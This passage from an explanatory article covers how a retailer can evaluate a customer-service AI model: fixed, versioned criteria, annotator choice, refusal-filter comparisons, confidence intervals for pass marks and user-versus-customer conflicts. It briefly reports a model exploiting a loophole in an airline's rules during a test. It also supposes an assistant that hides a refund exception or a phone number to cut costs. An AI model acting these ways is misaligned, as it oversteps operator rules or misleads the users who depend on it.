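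They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then return to look for errors and omissions. The study did not test whether criteria written in this order lead to better ratings, and it had only five experts in each field. But following the advice takes little work, and it gives the retailer a record of what it wanted before it got used to what the assistant could do.

That record helps when someone proposes to relax a criterion. The developers who changed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have become used to the model's mistakes. The head of customer service can ask whether she would have accepted the change before seeing how often the assistant failed. The rule about clean soles passes this test, because the returns department was already following it. The test would probably rule out a proposal to accept refund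 times that are wrong by a day or two, if it was made because the assistant keeps getting them wrong.

The retailer can allow for criteria drift and still use fixed criteria. It should number each version of the criteria, re-rate earlier replies after each change, and keep a test set that nobody has used to write the criteria.

Re-rating old replies prevents a change in the criteria from looking like a change in the assistant. Suppose 80% of the old assistant's replies passed under version 1 of the criteria, and 88% of the new assistant's replies pass under version 2. The retailer re-rates the old replies under version 2, and 86% pass. The new assistant is therefore only two percentage points better, and the other six points came from the new criteria.

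The version history should also record why a rating changed. According to *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of a similar tool called EvalAssist, users sometimes made a criterion more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own judgement instead.

For the test set, the retailer sets aside several hundred real questions from shoppers. The people who write the criteria or adjust the assistant don't see them. Once the version is final, the assistant answers the questions and annotators rate the replies.

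If a new kind of failure appears during the test, the retailer completes the test under the existing criteria, reports the new failure separately and adds a criterion to the next version. It can postpone the launch if the failure is serious. The next test will need new questions, because the old ones have influenced the criteria.

The retailer should keep all this in ordinary files. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, so a company that stored its criteria only there would have to move them.

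### One expert or several

In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Hamel Husain advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" who sets the standard. For a support assistant, this could be the director of customer service. Others can give advice, but having one person decide prevents conflicting ratings and long arguments. Husain thinks a company that needs five experts to judge a single conversation may have made its product too broad.

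The advice fits the invented retailer well. The retailer has one policy and one person responsible for it, and a vote among five annotators could not settle whether shoes with clean soles count as worn.

But using one expert only keeps disagreement out of the data. The expert may still be inconsistent from week to week or hold an unusual view. For example, a company that had appointed the strictest psychiatrist in Jafari's study might never have learned that a colleague disagreed.

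One expert may also overlook what matters to users. In Szymanski's study, dietitians set precise limits on sugar and fibre, while people who had consulted a dietitian asked for plain language, affordable food and clear layout. The researchers suggest collecting users' criteria during usability tests, which companies often run already.

The head of customer service can be the only person who makes the rulings and still have Ana and Ben rate the pilot set without her. If they often disagree with each other or with her, she hasn't put her standard into words clearly enough. Pasquali (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI & Agentic Systems*, repeats another of Husain's rules, that the expert's comments on each reply should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand.

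Husain recommends that larger organisations working across several fields or cultures use multiple annotators and check their agreement with kappa or a similar measure. A luxury brand might need one expert in Tokyo and another in Milan, since the same apology could sound too casual in one city and too stiff in the other. The brand could write separate criteria for each market instead of averaging the two experts' ratings.

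A company also needs many raters when it wants to know what a whole group of users would accept. An expert who can rule on the returns policy can't tell the company how opinion divides among thousands of people.

### Choosing between two filters

Kraus and Kroll, of Cisco, describe a case of this kind. A large technology company was choosing between two filters for a workplace AI assistant, each meant to block questions that could lead to inappropriate, biased or unprofessional answers. The researchers ran both filters on 7,795 questions that people had written for a public dataset, many of them about values or controversial subjects.

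| | Strict filter flagged it | Strict filter let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter flagged it | 64 | 23 |
| Lenient filter let it through | 988 | 6,720 |

The filters agreed on 87% of the questions, but kappa was only 0.09, because most of that agreement was on questions that neither flagged. The strict filter flagged about 12 times as many questions as the lenient one. These figures don't show which filter was better, since the lenient one might miss too much and the strict one might block reasonable questions.

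Kraus and Kroll therefore took 50 of the 988 questions that only the strict filter had flagged, and asked people who resembled the assistant's users to judge them. They recruited 86 English-speaking graduates online and excluded six who failed an attention check. The remaining 80 each judged ten questions, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each one called for a subjective response or one based on personal values.

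Individual participants agreed poorly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. But each question had about 16 ratings, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the averages would have a reliability of roughly 0.8. Most averages were close to "yes", and a smaller group were close to "no". The researchers concluded that users were cautious too, and recommended the strict filter.

The study was a reasonable way to learn how users see disputed questions, but it didn't directly ask what the company had to decide. Someone can think that "Which of these two slogans is better?" calls for an opinion and still want the assistant to answer it. The researchers could have asked, "Should an assistant at work refuse to answer this?" They also sampled only questions on which the filters disagreed in one direction, so the results don't show how much both filters missed.

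Even if the company had asked users directly, it would still have had to decide whether the assistant should refuse a question when, say, 60% of users wanted a refusal and 40% wanted an answer. It is better to decide how large a majority is enough before seeing the results, when nobody knows which filter the decision will favour.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

Suppose the retailer requires 90% of replies to pass. It rates 100 fresh replies, and 92 of them do. The assistant appears to have met the standard, but another 100 replies might give a different result. The Wilson formula gives a range of plausible values for the true pass rate:

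(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of passes, n is the number of replies, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.92 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 85% to 96%. The assistant's true pass rate could easily be below 90%, so the test has not shown that it meets the standard.

The retailer could require the whole interval to be above 90%. The table shows how many replies would then have to pass.

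| Replies rated | Passes needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 96.0% |
| 200 | 189 | 94.5% |
| 500 | 464 | 92.8% |
| 1,000 | 919 | 91.9% |

Good assistants often fail small tests. An assistant with a true pass rate of 95% has only a 44% chance of getting the 96 passes it needs out of 100. With 500 replies, its chance of meeting the requirement is about 99%. A retailer that can afford only 100 ratings could accept more risk and launch with 92 passes, but it should choose that rule before the test and not describe the 90% standard as proven.

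The retailer also has to fix the number of replies in advance. If it keeps adding replies until the interval rises above 90%, a mediocre assistant has many chances to pass by luck. The replies should answer a representative sample of questions, because 100 answers to the question about worn shoes would reveal little about how well the assistant answers other questions.

The laboratories' examples don't specify some of these details. OpenAI suggests "70+% positively rated answers" as one target for an assistant that answers questions about documents. Before using such a target, the retailer would have to decide how many ratings it needs and who gives them, because a rate from users also depends on which users choose to rate answers.

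Anthropic gives a fuller example for a program that identifies the sentiment of social media posts. The target is a score of at least 0.85 on a standard accuracy measure, using 10,000 varied posts set aside for testing. The retailer probably can't pay people to rate 10,000 replies, but it can also name its measure, pass mark and test set together.

### Failures that an average can hide

A pass rate counts a missing link and a promise of a forbidden refund equally. Suppose 92 of version A's 100 replies pass, and the other eight fail only because they don't link to the form. Version B gets 96 passes, but its four failures all promise refunds the retailer does not give. If the retailer compared only pass rates, it would launch version B.

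A developer in Shankar and colleagues' study likewise distinguished criteria where some failures are tolerable from criteria that "must absolutely pass". The retailer should count its unacceptable failures separately and set a limit for them, such as none in the test.

The true rate of serious failures can be well above zero even when a sample contains none. If 3% of replies contained a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in 100 replies would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. So after 100 replies without a serious failure, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies, so the retailer would need about 3,000 replies without a serious failure to be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

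Anthropic's *Define your success criteria* gives an example of a good safety criterion: a content filter flags less than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs as toxic. Nine flagged outputs would meet it, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.17%, so the true rate could still be above 0.1%. With three or fewer flagged outputs, the whole interval would be below 0.1%.

Waiting for serious failures to turn up in ordinary traffic is therefore expensive. OpenAI advises companies to include or invent cases that are rare but costly if the system handles them badly. The retailer could write 300 questions designed to trigger mistakes, such as "Your colleague already promised me a refund, can you confirm it?" It should report these results separately from the main pass rate, because ordinary shoppers rarely ask such questions.

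It should also ask each important question several times, since the assistant's answers vary. An assistant that answers a question correctly 92% of the time has a 43% chance of answering it correctly for ten shoppers in a row. Anthropic recommends measuring this consistency for products whose users expect a reliable answer every time.

The retailer's full rule might be to launch if at least 464 of 500 fresh replies pass and there are no unacceptable failures in those replies or in the 300 difficult cases. If there is one, the team finds the cause, fixes it and tests again with new questions.

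### When the customer and the user want different things

The retailer pays for the assistant and writes the criteria, but the shopper depends on the answers. Their interests usually overlap, since both want a correct answer quickly. When their interests differ, a reply can meet every criterion and still serve the shopper badly.

Anthropic reports that in a simulated customer service test, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's rules while handling a flight booking, and got the user a better result than the test's designers had expected. The test counted this as a failure. An airline might agree, because it would lose money, or it might be happy for customers to use any option its rules allow. The airline has to decide whether its assistant should look for such options, since a more capable model can't settle that question. It may also want to rewrite the rule.

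A reply can be good even when it disappoints the user. A shopper who wants to return shoes that are worn but not defective may give a thumbs down to a polite and accurate refusal. The retailer is entitled to its policy, and the assistant would only make things worse by promising an exception.

Other conflicts come from a poorly chosen outcome. The discount retailer wants fewer contacts with staff, and an assistant could achieve this by never mentioning the phone number. Calls would fall because some shoppers would solve their problems alone and others would give up. The retailer could instead count how many shoppers with faulty shoes completed a claim, which would show that some were giving up.

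The most serious conflict arises when the customer benefits from what the user doesn't know. Suppose a retailer's assistant replies, "We don't accept worn shoes", and leaves out the exception for faulty shoes. Most shoppers with faultless shoes would lose nothing. But someone whose shoe heel broke on the first day might throw the shoes away, which would save the retailer a refund. A manager who looked only at the cost of returns could call this a good answer.

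Customers can reasonably choose an assistant's tone, the length of its replies and how generous to be with exceptions, but they shouldn't have it mislead the people who use it. One practical check is whether the retailer would publish a criterion on its website. It could publish "Tell shoppers about the exception for faulty shoes" without embarrassment, but probably not "Mention the exception only if the shopper asks".

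OpenAI advises companies to build signals from users into their tests. The retailer could do this by reading a sample of replies that met its criteria but got a thumbs down from the shopper. Some of those shoppers will simply dislike the policy. Others may have followed the assistant's instructions and found that the form rejected their claim, a problem that no criterion in the first version would have caught.
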